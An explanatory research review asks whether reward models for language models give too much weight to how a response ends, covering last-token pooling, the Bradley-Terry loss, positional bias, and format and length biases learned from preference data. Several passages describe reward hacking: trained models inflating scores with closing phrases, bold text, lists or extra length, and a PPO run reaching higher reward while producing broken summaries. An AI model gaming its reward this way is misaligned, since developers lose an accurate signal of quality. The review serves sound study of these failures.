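# Do reward models give too much weight to how a response ends?

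## How a reward model reads a response and gives it one score

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number for how good the response is. Developers of large language models train it on people's choices between pairs of responses, then use its scores where asking a person every time would be far too slow. The usual kind gives one score for the whole response, called a sequence-level score, and computes it from the model's internal state at the last token (a token is a word or a piece of one). Earlier words can affect the score only through that last state. This is a reason to suspect that the score depends too much on how a response ends, such as on a closing phrase or a final answer in bold. The suspicion may be wrong, and most of the relevant studies were designed to measure something else.

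### What the scores are for

In best-of-N selection, the simplest use of a reward model, a language model samples N responses to one prompt, the reward model scores each, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. Developers also filter training data this way, and Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) point out in *One Bias After Another* that fixing the reward model therefore helps in several places.

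Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself so that it produces higher-scoring responses. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes two common algorithms. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains an extra network, the critic, to help estimate how much better than expected a response did. GRPO has no critic and instead samples a group of responses to the same prompt. It gives each one an advantage A = (r − μ)/s, where r is the response's score and μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose four responses are equally good, but one scores 3 because its closing phrase happens to raise the score, while the others score 1. The mean is 1.5 and s is about 0.87. The response with the phrase gets an advantage of about +1.7 and the others about −0.6, so the update makes the model more likely to use the phrase again.

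Errors of this sort can grow during training. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) reproduces OpenAI's early work on training models to summarize Reddit posts. Two of the runs with 1-billion-parameter models reached a higher reward, but a GPT judge preferred their summaries to human-written ones less than 20% of the time. The trained model was running words together without spaces.

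Developers can do without a learned reward model when a program can check every answer, as the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains for its own training. Some learned reward models are generative, meaning they compare two responses and write out a verdict in words. Wang and colleagues trained a generative model and an ordinary scoring model on the same preference data. The generative model ranked pairs much better, but most of its lead disappeared in reinforcement learning, which requires a number for each response. Scoring models produce that number directly, and the question about endings concerns them.

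### From tokens to one number

To build a reward model, developers take a pretrained language model and replace its last part. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) divides the resulting model into a backbone, a pooling step and a regression head.

The software first joins the prompt and the response into one sequence of n tokens, normally ending with an end-of-sequence token, which marks where the response stops. The backbone then computes a vector at each position, called the hidden state, and updates it layer by layer. For example, the openly available reward model Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, according to *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026). The final layer outputs the hidden states h₁ to hₙ.

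Within each layer, attention lets a position take in information from other positions. Language models that generate text use causal attention, which lets each token draw on itself and earlier tokens but not on later ones. So h₁ depends on one token, h₂ on two, and only hₙ can depend on all of them. If a response makes a mistake in its fifth sentence, no state from the first four sentences can reflect it. This is the standard argument for reading the score at the end. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) states that under causal attention the last token "naturally aggregates information from the entire response". The argument shows that hₙ can contain information from the whole response, but training determines how much of the early text it does contain, and in what proportion.

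Pooling is any rule that turns the many hidden states into one vector. Taking the last state is one such rule; averaging all of them, or weighting them with learned weights, would be others. With last-token pooling the head is then a single line of arithmetic:

r = w·hₙ + b

The reward model multiplies each of the 4,096 numbers in hₙ by its own weight in w, sums the products, and adds a constant b to get the score. *CRISP* (2026), which trains reward models for culturally appropriate replies, uses this formula on two recent Qwen3 models. It starts from a random w and trains the head and the whole backbone together.

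Software defaults are a major reason reward models use the last token. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that most people implement a reward model with a general-purpose text-classification class or something similar. According to Hugging Face's *CTRL* documentation page, one such class classifies from the last token, "as other causal models (e.g. GPT-2) do".

Reward models that score a response at its last token don't all use the same kind of token. Programs process responses in batches and fill out the shorter ones with padding tokens, so the code looks for the last token that is not padding. In the summarization replication, Huang and colleagues made sure that this was the end-of-sequence token by using a separate token for padding. Many developers use one token for both, in which case the same search would skip the end marker and land on the last piece of visible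 text, perhaps a full stop. Huang and colleagues also pass on a remark by the researcher Andrej Karpathy that OpenAI's newer systems read the reward at a dedicated special token.

"Late" can also refer to the model's layers rather than to position in the text. Nadaf applied w to the final token's state after each layer of the Skywork model. The gap between preferred and rejected responses reached half its final size only about nine tenths of the way through the layers. Because this test used only the final token's state, it doesn't show which part of the text the gap came from.

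### Training on pairs

The training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the one that a person (or another model) preferred. The usual loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. Lambert derives it as follows. Give each response a positive strength p, and let the probability that response i beats response j be pᵢ/(pᵢ + pⱼ). Now write each strength as p = e^r, so that the score r can be any number. Dividing top and bottom by e^(rᵢ) gives

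P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ)) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ)

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The Bradley-Terry loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the label, −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). Lowering it means pushing the preferred response's score up relative to the other.

Huang and colleagues' largest reward model, with 6.9 billion parameters, scored two summaries of a post asking how to get over feelings for a friend. It gave −1.66 to a summary written by a person and −3.42 to one written by a model trained only to imitate human summaries. The gap is 1.76, and σ(1.76) is about 0.85, so the predicted chance that a person would prefer the human-written summary is about 85%. The loss for the pair would be 0.16 if a labeller preferred that summary and 1.92 if the labeller preferred the other.

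Both scores are negative, but the sign means nothing by itself, because adding 10 to each score would leave the gap, the probability and the loss unchanged. There is also reason not to rely heavily on the 85%. Huang and colleagues found that their reward models' probabilities did not match the actual rate of agreement very well, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model agreed with the human label on only about 69% of held-out pairs.

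*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the weight on each training pair's update as 1 − σ(Δ), where Δ is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. The weight is one half when the scores are tied. It falls toward zero as the chosen response scores further above the rejected one, and rises toward one as it scores further below. If two responses have nearly the same body but different endings, their scores may well start close together, and the update then depends mostly on the difference between the endings.

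### What the loss leaves open

The loss uses only the score at the final token of each of the two responses. Training also shapes the hidden states at earlier positions, but only because hₙ draws on them through attention. The loss therefore does not determine what the head would output if applied to h₅ or h₅₀.

*A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents a theorem that a reward model can minimize the Bradley-Terry loss on full responses while assigning any values to partial ones. For example, a model could output zero at every position except the last, where it outputs the correct score. It would reach the minimum training loss, but its earlier outputs would be useless. The theorem concerns only what the loss permits, and a real network might still produce sensible scores partway through a response.

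A standard reward model's score halfway through a response is generally a poor guide to the response's quality. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) trained seven standard reward models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and tested how often they scored the better of two responses higher. They were right 84% to 94% of the time when the scores were read at the final token. At the midpoint, five of the seven were within about two percentage points of chance (50%), and the two largest Qwen models reached 60%. Having only half the response to judge explains only part of the drop, because models that Nikulkov trained to give meaningful scores throughout a response did better at the same midpoint.

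In older work, Huang and colleagues applied the head at every token of their summaries, including those where its output is untrained. The scores before the end-of-sequence token were "almost always negative" for all their reward models and for text from every model they tried. In the example they print, the opening tokens score between about −4 and −7. Over the last words, "leave me alone?", the score rises from −4.63 to −3.93 to −1.83, then to 0.24 at the question mark and 0.65 at the end-of-sequence token. These were Pythia models of at most 6.9 billion parameters scoring short summaries, so the exact pattern may not hold for current models on long answers.

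The training loss had no term for the −4.63, so that number is not a rating of the unfinished summary, and the climb does not prove that the last few words entirely determine the score. Huang and colleagues set the constant b so that human reference summaries score zero on average. The same b applies at every position, so a negative score midway only means that it is lower than the score of a typical finished reference. They call the reward "undefined" for a response that stops without its end-of-sequence token, and PPO training commonly substitutes a fixed penalty.

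A fair test has to compare two finished responses, each with its own proper final token. Ending sensitivity is how much the score r changes when only the last part of a response changes. If ending e′ replaces ending e after the same prompt x and body a, the sensitivity is r(x, a + e′) − r(x, a + e). Ending bias is the part of that change that a difference in quality does not justify. If the last line of a math solution changes from the right answer to a wrong one, the score should fall, perhaps by a lot, and that fall is sensitivity without bias. A large rise would be hard to justify if the new last line only expressed hope that the explanation was useful. Measuring sensitivity requires only a reward model and two texts, but measuring bias also requires a judgment about quality, which people can disagree about.

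### Three things called position bias

Researchers use "position bias" for several effects, and most search results for the phrase are about something other than endings. A reward model has an ending bias if the same sentence changes the score more at the end of a response than near the start.

Fein and colleagues tested how the position of the correct answer in a list of four options affects five reward models. The list was in the prompt. When the options were written as a running sentence, the correct response stayed the same and only the prompt changed. On grade-school math, an older model built on DeBERTa was 37 percentage points more accurate when the correct option came last. One of the newer models, Skywork-Llama-8B, was 24 points more accurate when the correct option came first. These effects are large, but this test did not vary how the response ended.

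The third use of "position bias" concerns language models that judge two responses side by side. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges each compared 1,200 pairs in both orders. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order changed the verdict in 24% of pairs for the most consistent judge and 53% for the least consistent. An ordinary reward model cannot make this error because it scores each response in a separate pass. The design in *You Only Judge Once* is an exception, since it puts several responses into one pass. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), groups the order of responses shown to a judge with the order of options in a multiple-choice question, so a figure quoted for "position bias" may refer to either.

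### Three views of the weight on endings

Reward models could be sensitive to endings for three reasons, and more than one may apply. The first is the readout, since a score computed from hₙ alone may overweight the tokens closest to hₙ. The second is the preference data. Labellers may favour responses with certain closings and formats, and a reward model would learn that preference from their choices whatever kind of pooling it used. The third is that endings may deserve their weight, because the end is often where a response commits to an answer or turns out to be unfinished. One way to test these explanations would be to replace last-token pooling with an average and retrain on the same pairs. If the readout is at fault, ending bias should shrink. If the data are at fault, most of the bias should remain. If endings deserve their weight, the sensitivity should remain, but little of it would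 count as bias. Nobody seems to have published this experiment, so the evidence has to come from studies that cut responses short, added closing phrases or changed the pooling for other reasons.

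## The view that reading the last token makes endings count too much

One argument against reading only the last token is that a single vector, hₙ, has to represent the whole response. The head of the Skywork reward model reads 4,096 numbers whether the response is one line long or ten pages. If part of a long response fails to reach hₙ, the argument goes, it is more likely to be the early part, because late tokens have a shorter route to hₙ and nothing in the training loss specifically rewards keeping early information. Both reasons are partly true.

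### How a token reaches the final state

A transformer layer adds its output to each token's existing hidden state instead of replacing it. Engineers call this a residual connection. It gives the last token's own starting vector a direct route up to hₙ, while information from any other token has to pass through attention at least once. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, calculates what follows in an untrained network, where each token's attention spreads evenly over itself and everything before it. Each layer then applies the matrix

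N = (1 − α)I + αM

where I leaves every state as it was, M replaces it with the average of the states up to that point, and α sets the proportions. After H layers, the last row of N^H gives each input token's share of hₙ. For two layers, ten tokens and α = ½, the shares are easy to work out by hand. The same matrix also gives each token's share if the model averaged all ten final states instead.

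| Token | Share of the last token's state | Share of the average of all ten states |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 30% |
| 5 | 7% | 8% |
| 9 | 6% | 4% |
| 10 | 30% | 3% |

The tenth token has by far the largest share of its own final state, but the ninth has a smaller share than the first, because at the first layer the first token feeds into all ten states and the ninth feeds into only two.

Only the last token, then, has the short route. In many reward models that is the end-of-sequence token, which is the same in every response and so cannot by itself make one response score higher than another. A closing phrase comes just before it, where influence is lowest by this calculation. Chowdhury found a similar pattern in an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model, but training spread the spike at the last token backward to earlier tokens.

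Positional encodings, the part of a model that represents word order, may also give closing phrases more weight. One such encoding, ALiBi, lowers the attention between two tokens in proportion to the distance between them. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, prove that encodings of this kind shift influence toward recent tokens, as stronger residual connections do, while causal masking shifts it toward early ones. They also measured how strongly each input token affects the prediction at the last position in ten pretrained language models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. Early and recent tokens often counted for more than those in the middle. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) found that in smaller models such as GPT-2, the weight on recent tokens grew steadily from layer to layer, with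 only a weak preference for early ones.

These were all models that predict the next word, and recent words are usually a good guide to the next word. *ReverseEOL* (2026) likewise says that, in a language model without further training, the last token's state is biased toward predicting what comes next rather than capturing what the text means. Reward training has to adapt that state to a different use.

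The Bradley-Terry loss rewards any information that helps separate the preferred response from the other one, including information from early in the response. But once a late cue separates a pair well, the loss gives the model little incentive to find other cues in that pair. A pair with a score gap of 3 in the right direction gets an update weight of about 0.05, a tenth of its weight at a tie. This version of the argument only works if the preference data contain such late cues, so the last-token readout would not be the only cause.

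*Hierarchical Token Prepending* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives a theorem that limits how much a small change to each token can affect the readout. Let A(j, i) be the share of token j's final state that comes from input token i, counting every layer. In a response of n tokens, the effect of changing token i is at most K·A(n, i) with last-token pooling, where K is a constant that depends on the network. With averaging, it is at most K/n times the sum of A(j, i) over all positions j. Earlier tokens can't draw on the last one, so for the last token that sum has only one term, A(n, n). Averaging therefore lowers the last token's limit by a factor of 500 in a 500-token response.

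These are upper limits, and a trained network may stay far below them. The theorem also does not show that averaging would be neutral. In the ten-token example, averaging cuts the last token's share from 30% to 3% and raises the first token's from 12% to 30%, so the tilt would move from the end of the response to the start.

### Zang's attention and masking experiments

Zang (2025), in *Alleviating Attention Hacking in Discriminative Reward Modeling through Interaction Distillation*, makes this argument about reward models directly and supports it with data. Zang trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, a public collection of paired dialogues from the AI company Anthropic, then divided each sequence in the test set, prompt and response together, into ten equal parts and recorded how attention built up from the first to the last. Attention grew fairly steadily when the model ranked the pair correctly,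 but jumped in the late parts when it ranked the pair wrongly.

Zang then masked the sequences from the front, a stretch at a time, and measured accuracy again. Accuracy stayed stable at first and dropped sharply only after about 80% of the sequence was masked. Zang concludes that reward models focus too much on late tokens and lose the meaning of the prompt, and calls this "attention hacking".

The explanation offered is that causal attention "inherently prevents interaction with preceding tokens". This is backwards, since causal attention blocks the tokens that follow. If anything, it causes early tokens to receive more attention in total. If ten tokens each spread their attention evenly over themselves and the tokens before them, the first would receive about 29 times as much in total as the tenth. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*,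 prove that in networks with attention but no residual connections, the influence on every token converges on the first token of the text as the number of layers grows.

A better version of Zang's point is that early states contain less context than late ones because they cannot reflect later text. Ding and colleagues measured how much this matters for text embeddings, which are vectors that represent a text's meaning. They fed each text to the model twice, so that tokens in the second copy could draw on all of the first. When they blocked that connection, the average score on four sentence-similarity tasks fell from 68.00 to 54.25. A reward model might rely more on late states for the same reason. That would be an effect of the architecture, but Zang's experiments do not test for it.

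Another weakness of the attention measurements is that a token's attention weight can differ from its influence on the score. A layer multiplies each weight by a vector computed from the token's state, sums the results, and passes the sum through another matrix, so a token with a large weight and a small vector may contribute almost nothing. Herasimchyk and colleagues note that raw attention weights can miss these effects, and they checked their own influence measure by blanking out tokens. By the upper layers, the state at a late position also contains information from earlier text, so attention to that position is not only attention to late words. The jumps in misjudged cases could even be a symptom of difficulty, since hard pairs might produce both unusual attention and wrong rankings.

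### What the masked text contained

The masking experiment changes the input, so it avoids the problem with attention weights. Its weakness is the dataset, for which crowdworkers talked with a model and compared two candidate replies to the same conversation. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which introduced the data, a prompt may contain several turns of dialogue, followed by a single response. The two sequences in a pair therefore share the earlier conversation and differ in the last reply.

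*Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024), an audit of the dataset, reports that prompts in the test split average 157.3 tokens, chosen replies 72.7 and rejected replies 69.7. On these averages, the reply begins about 68% of the way through the sequence. Masking the first six stretches therefore mostly removes text that both sequences share, which can help rank the replies only by showing what they are responding to.

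That explains much of the flat part of Zang's curve. It suggests the model could rank many pairs without the conversation. This would be a defect, but a different one from overweighting endings.

Accuracy had not yet dropped sharply at 80% masking, when about 37% of the average reply was gone. A dialogue with a one-line question and a long reply would start losing reply text much sooner than average. So the model probably did not need the opening of many replies. It may not have needed the closing either, because a rude or unhelpful reply is often recognisable from any large piece of it. Masking from the front always removes the ending last, so it cannot show that endings matter more than openings. Showing that would require a second curve with the reply masked from the back, or experiments that cut finished responses in different places.

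### Training a reward model to imitate a bidirectional one

Zang's remedy, interaction distillation, starts with a smaller model, DeBERTa, as the teacher. DeBERTa has bidirectional attention, so each token can draw on the tokens after it as well as those before it. It reads the chosen and rejected sequences joined together, which produces an attention map with four blocks. Two blocks cover attention within a single sequence, and the other two cover attention from one sequence to the other.

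The reward model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, reads the two sequences separately as usual. During training, the method takes the vectors from which the reward model computes its attention and uses them to compute the same four blocks without the causal mask. The total loss is

L = L_BT + η·L_ID

where L_BT is the Bradley-Terry loss, L_ID measures the distance between the teacher's map and the reward model's simulated one, and η sets the balance. The default compares only the top layer of each model. Training takes about 5% longer per batch, and scoring a response costs nothing extra, since the finished model runs exactly as before.

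Zang then used the reward model to train language models with PPO. GPT-4o compared their answers with those of language models trained with a standard reward model. The figures are averages over five rounds of 100 samples each.

| Task | Wins | Ties | Losses | Win rate without ties | Win rate with ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful dialogue | 37 | 39 | 24 | 60.66% | 56.5% |
| Harmless dialogue | 42 | 36 | 22 | 65.63% | 60% |
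| Summarization | 49 | 21 | 30 | 62.03% | 59.5% |

The new reward model also ranked pairs better on six categories from two benchmarks, with an average accuracy of 68.08% against 64.83%. The gains look real but moderate. These results don't show whether the gains come from giving endings less weight, because neither a win rate nor benchmark accuracy measures how the score responds to a changed ending.

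When Zang removed the blocks for attention between the two responses, the win rates on the dialogue tasks were 58.44% and 62.98%, only slightly lower than with the full method. Removing the blocks for attention within a sequence instead lowered them to 52.45% and 57.23%. So most of the benefit comes from attention within a single sequence, which fits Zang's account better than the full method's results alone. But those blocks cover every pair of positions in the prompt and response, without singling out the late ones.

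Another comparison is evidence against this explanation. Zang had first trained the DeBERTa teacher on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled for whether one follows from the other. With a DeBERTa teacher that skipped this step, the win rates were 54.14% and 61.33%. Both teachers have the same bidirectional attention, so if a missing direction of attention were the main problem, the teacher without SNLI training should have been nearly as good. Much of the gain seems to depend on what the teacher had learned about comparing sentences.

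Reward models with bidirectional attention can also favour late text. In tests by Fein and colleagues, the DeBERTa reward model that favoured the last option in a running list did the same when the options were lettered.

A reward model trained with interaction distillation still has a causal mask and still computes its score from hₙ. If the method does reduce ending bias, then changing the training is enough to reduce it, and the bias is not an unavoidable result of last-token pooling.

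### Recency in text embeddings

Search engines use text embeddings to find documents whose vectors are close to the query's vector. Many embedding models, including those in *Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Can Be Strong and Efficient Retrievers* (2026), use the same end-of-sequence readout as reward models. If this readout gives too much weight to endings in general, these models should find a document more easily when the relevant passage comes last.

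Developers of embedding models often say that reading the last token creates a recency bias. *NV-Embed* (2024) states that last-token embeddings "may suffer from *recency bias*" and gives this as a reason for a new pooling layer. *Causal2Vec* (2025) states without the "may" that the embedding depends heavily on tokens near the end, and cites earlier studies for this.

Measurements on untuned models show that the last token's state summarizes a text poorly. On SciFact, a test of retrieving scientific evidence, Ding and colleagues got a score of 42.10 out of 100 from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model when they averaged the hidden states, and 0.35 when they used only the last one. Last-token embeddings also got sharply worse as the input grew longer. But neither result shows that the end of the text dominated that state, and nobody had trained these models to summarize a text in it.

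Last-token pooling works much worse when a model has not been trained for it. *What Makes Decoder-Based Sentence Embeddings Strong?* (2026) switched finished embedding models to last-token pooling without retraining them, and the average score fell by 23.2 points for a causal model and 25.9 for a bidirectional one. Since the bidirectional model lost at least as much, the drop came from reading a state that training had not prepared for this use, whereas reward models do train the state they read.

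Embedding models with a trained last-token readout are therefore the better comparison, and they can favor the beginning of a text instead. In *Dwell in the Beginning*, Coelho, Martins and colleagues (2024) tested RepLLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter causal model with this readout. They took the documents that answer 1,130 search queries and moved the relevant passage to ten evenly spaced positions. RepLLaMA found the documents most easily when the passage came first, and moving it anywhere else made the results worse than leaving the documents unchanged. This is likely because the relevant passage begins within the first 746 characters in half of the training documents.

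Embedding models commonly favour the beginning of a text. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) found this bias across the retrieval models it tested. In *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* (2025), the retrieval score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 embedding model fell from 87.45 for questions about the start of a passage to 81.79 for questions about the end. In *Position-Aware Heterogeneous Information Retrieval Benchmark*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that most of the ten models they tested favoured beginnings. The exception was NV-Embed-v2, which unexpectedly favoured endings. The developers of the earlier version, NV-Embed, had replaced last-token pooling partly to avoid recency bias.

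The position from which a model reads its embedding can still matter. Many bidirectional embedding models use the state of a special token at the start of the text. *LMK > CLS* (2026) shows that this biases the embedding toward early text, because positional encoding weakens attention to distant tokens, and that training on short texts increases the bias. A different pooling rule showed no such bias. This is the best support from embedding models for the idea that a readout gives more weight to nearby text, although here that text is the opening.

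CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, takes its text vector from an end-of-text token, but *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) found that versions trained on long captions favour the early sentences. Averaging over all the tokens instead lowered performance by one or two percent and left the bias in place. Dropping the summary sentences that opened the training captions reduced the bias.

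## The view that the bias comes from preference data

In reward models, as in CLIP, the training data may matter more than the pooling. On this view, human raters and AI judges favour certain styles, the reward model learns to score those styles higher, and the last-token readout only passes the preference on. If so, changing the labels should change the bias a lot.

The best evidence for this view concerns format bias, a preference for features such as bold text, lists or emojis regardless of content. Formatting often runs through a whole response, so a format bias does not necessarily give extra weight to the ending.

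### Format preferences in 2024

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) compared the preferred and rejected answers in several large preference datasets. One contains about 50,000 votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. Its preferred answers averaged 192 words and its rejected ones 160. An exclamation mark appeared in 18.5% of the preferred answers and 15.8% of the rejected ones. People also favoured bold text, lists and an affirmative opening such as "Sure, here are". GPT-4 shared these preferences, usually more strongly, and also favoured emojis and links, which people did not. In about 170,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4, preferred answers averaged 325 words and rejected ones 239.

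These averages cannot separate style from quality, since a better language model might also use more formatting. So Zhang and colleagues took responses that contained a given format, removed only the format, and asked GPT-4 and six open models to compare the two versions, using 200 pairs for each format. A judge with no format bias would choose the formatted version about 50% of the time.

| Judge | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link | Affirmative opening |
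|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 80.5% | 87.3% | 88.8% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 77.8% | 75.0% | 85.0% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 34.5% | 27.0% | 28.5% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 28.5% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 38.0% | 62.0% | 30.5% |

GPT-4 Turbo and Skywork-Critic write their verdicts in words, and the other three models output scores. Those two favoured all six formats, so a format bias does not require a scoring head. The comparison is imperfect because a written verdict, like a score but unlike a human rating, starts from the model's state at the last token it has read.

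The last two rows are more informative because OffsetBias is FsfairX after further training on data meant to remove several other biases. Both are 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models with a Bradley-Terry score, but the format preferences changed with the training data. The win rate fell by 18 points for bold text and rose by 15.5 points for lists. FsfairX's win rate of 15% for emojis is a strong bias against them, although Zhang and colleagues describe the model as unbiased on emojis and exclamation marks.

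Win rates measure how consistent a preference is, so they can make a small preference look large. When two responses differ only in formatting, even a tiny bonus for formatting decides the comparison. In an example from *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026), FsfairX scores two explanations of why leaves change colour. A false but well-formatted one gets −3.031, and a true, plain one gets −3.047. The false one wins by 0.016, which corresponds to a predicted 50.4% chance that a person would prefer it.

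Formatting can still outweigh a difference in quality. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4 preferred the more rigorous of two correct solutions to a problem about the length of a shadow, but it switched to the other solution when parts of that one were put in bold.

### Implanting a format bias and removing it

Zhang and colleagues also created format biases on purpose. They removed the samples that contained bold text or lists from UltraFeedback, a dataset with preference labels from GPT-4. They then added a small number of pairs in which the preferred response had the format and the rejected one was the same response without it, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 reward model on each mixture.

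| Biased pairs added | Win rate for bold | Win rate for lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not tested alone | 79.5% |

The dataset had 71,600 pairs, so 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs. Because the architecture was the same in every run, only the data could have produced the difference.

Deleting data also removed a bias. A reward model trained on the same source with the formatted responses left in had win rates of 89.0% for bold text and 92.5% for lists. When Zhang and colleagues deleted every pair that contained either format, the rates fell to 49.0% and 52.5%. This removed 57% of the pairs, and accuracy on the difficult chat questions in RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, fell from 71.4% to 64.4%.

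They found a cheaper method by training a reward model with two outputs, r_A for quality and r_D for format. The Bradley-Terry loss applies to their sum. An added penalty,

|ρ(r_A, c)| − ρ(r_D, c)

uses c, the amount of formatting in each response, and ρ, the correlation over a batch of responses. Lowering the penalty pushes the quality score's correlation with formatting toward zero and the format score's correlation up. The win rates came down to 50.5% and 53.0%, and accuracy on the difficult chat questions was 72.8%, slightly better than without the correction.

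The experiments on format bias test the data view very directly, and they show that the preference comes from the data. But any reward model, whatever its pooling, would have trouble learning to favour a format that its training data never reward, so the experiments leave open whether a different readout would have learned a weaker or stronger preference.

### How selection and training exploit the bias

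The format of an answer is usually easier to change than its quality, so a format bias is easy to exploit. Zhang and colleagues first tested best-of-N selection on responses from a Llama 3 model. With the reward model they had biased toward bold text and lists, the share of selected responses with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9% as the number of candidates grew, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. The share of selected responses with these formats also rose with the reward model trained on the filtered data.

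Training can change what a language model writes, while selection only chooses among responses it already writes. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses, making the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. Zhang and colleagues formed each pair from the best and worst of five samples, as scored by the reward model. In the offline version, they sampled responses to all 60,000 prompts once. In the iterative version, they used 20,000 prompts in each of three rounds and sampled from the updated model each time.

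| Model | Responses with bold | Responses with lists | AlpacaEval win rate | MATH accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 30.0% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 31.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 30.7% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 30.6% |

Iterative DPO and PPO, which both kept sampling from the model as it changed, led to much more bold text than offline DPO. One round of iterative DPO with a third of the prompts produced about as much formatting as the whole offline run. Each round raises the share of formatted samples, so the reward model then has more of them to reward.

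The model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark on which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with reference answers, tripled under iterative DPO. Its accuracy on MATH, a set of mathematics problems with checkable answers, hardly changed. Some of the gain on AlpacaEval was probably real improvement in open-ended answers, but GPT-4's bias toward bold text makes it hard to tell how much.

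### Length bias and later measurements

Length bias is a reward model's tendency to score longer responses higher regardless of how helpful they are. Shinoda and colleagues measured it by splitting RewardBench pairs according to whether the better response was longer or shorter. FsfairX ranked 95.1% of pairs correctly when the better response was longer and 77.9% when it was shorter. For GRM, a 2-billion-parameter model built on Gemma 2, the figures were 89.9% and 89.3%. Both models put a scoring head on a causal transformer, so this design alone does not force a large length bias. When the researchers used FsfairX to choose training pairs for a Llama 3 model, the Llama model's answers became about 20% longer.

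Length bias complicates any test of endings. Adding a closing phrase makes the response longer, so a higher score might come from the added length. A fair comparison needs a version with equally long text added somewhere else.

Style biases were still common in the reward models that researchers tested in 2026. The RM-Bench benchmark measures them by pairing correct and incorrect answers in different styles. The correct answer has better formatting than the incorrect one in Easy pairs, the same formatting in Normal pairs, and worse formatting in Hard pairs. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) report baseline results for six 8-billion-parameter reward models, which averaged 88% on Easy, 74% on Normal and 46% on Hard, slightly below chance. Scale helps only a little. Shinoda and colleagues tested a 70-billion-parameter model that led RewardBench in December 2025, and it scored 93% on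 Easy and 52% on Hard.

In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) built a harder test from newer Chatbot Arena votes, using pairs in which style and human preference conflict. The five reward models they tested agreed with the human choice only 32.8% of the time on average. A Skywork model built on Qwen3, the newest model family in the comparison, agreed 22.9% of the time. The voters disregarded style in these pairs and the reward models usually did not, so the models' preference for style must be stronger than the voters' or less sensitive to context. Imitating the raters would not produce that difference on its own.

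### What preference datasets contain

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, looked for the preferences in seven widely used datasets without choosing candidates in advance. They converted each response in a pair into an embedding and subtracted one from the other. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents a vector with a few features from a fixed list, to learn 32 features for each dataset, about four of them active in a typical pair. They used a language model to describe each feature and a regression to estimate how much it changed a response's chance of winning, holding the difference in length constant. The team removed questions with objectively correct answers, so the results concern taste more than correctness.

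Formatting still affected win rates after this control for length. In data from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), Markdown formatting such as headings, lists and bold text raised the win rate by 19 percentage points. In Community Alignment, a dataset about values and everyday advice, writing in prose instead of lists lowered the win rate by 48 points, though an estimated 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs.

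In HH-RLHF, the dialogue dataset on which Zang trained a reward model, a generic closing question such as "Anything else?" was associated with a win rate 8 points higher. This feature was active in 9% of pairs. Politeness in general did not have the same effect. Explicitly offering help changed the win rate by about 1 point, and affirmations or good wishes did not change it.

Results from other datasets vary. In PRISM, a collection of conversations often about contested topics, responses that asked a follow-up question had a win rate 5 points lower than those that didn't. On Reddit, their win rate was 9 points higher. If reward models learn from data which endings to favor, a model trained on HH-RLHF or Reddit should score follow-up questions higher than a model trained on PRISM would.

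These are correlations, and Movva and colleagues warn that a feature may not have caused the choice. A response that ends with a question may also differ in tone or completeness. On HH-RLHF, the features captured only 30% of a trained reward model's improvement over chance, compared with 93% on LMArena. The features therefore miss most of what decided the HH-RLHF labels, and the closing question is a small part of what they do capture.

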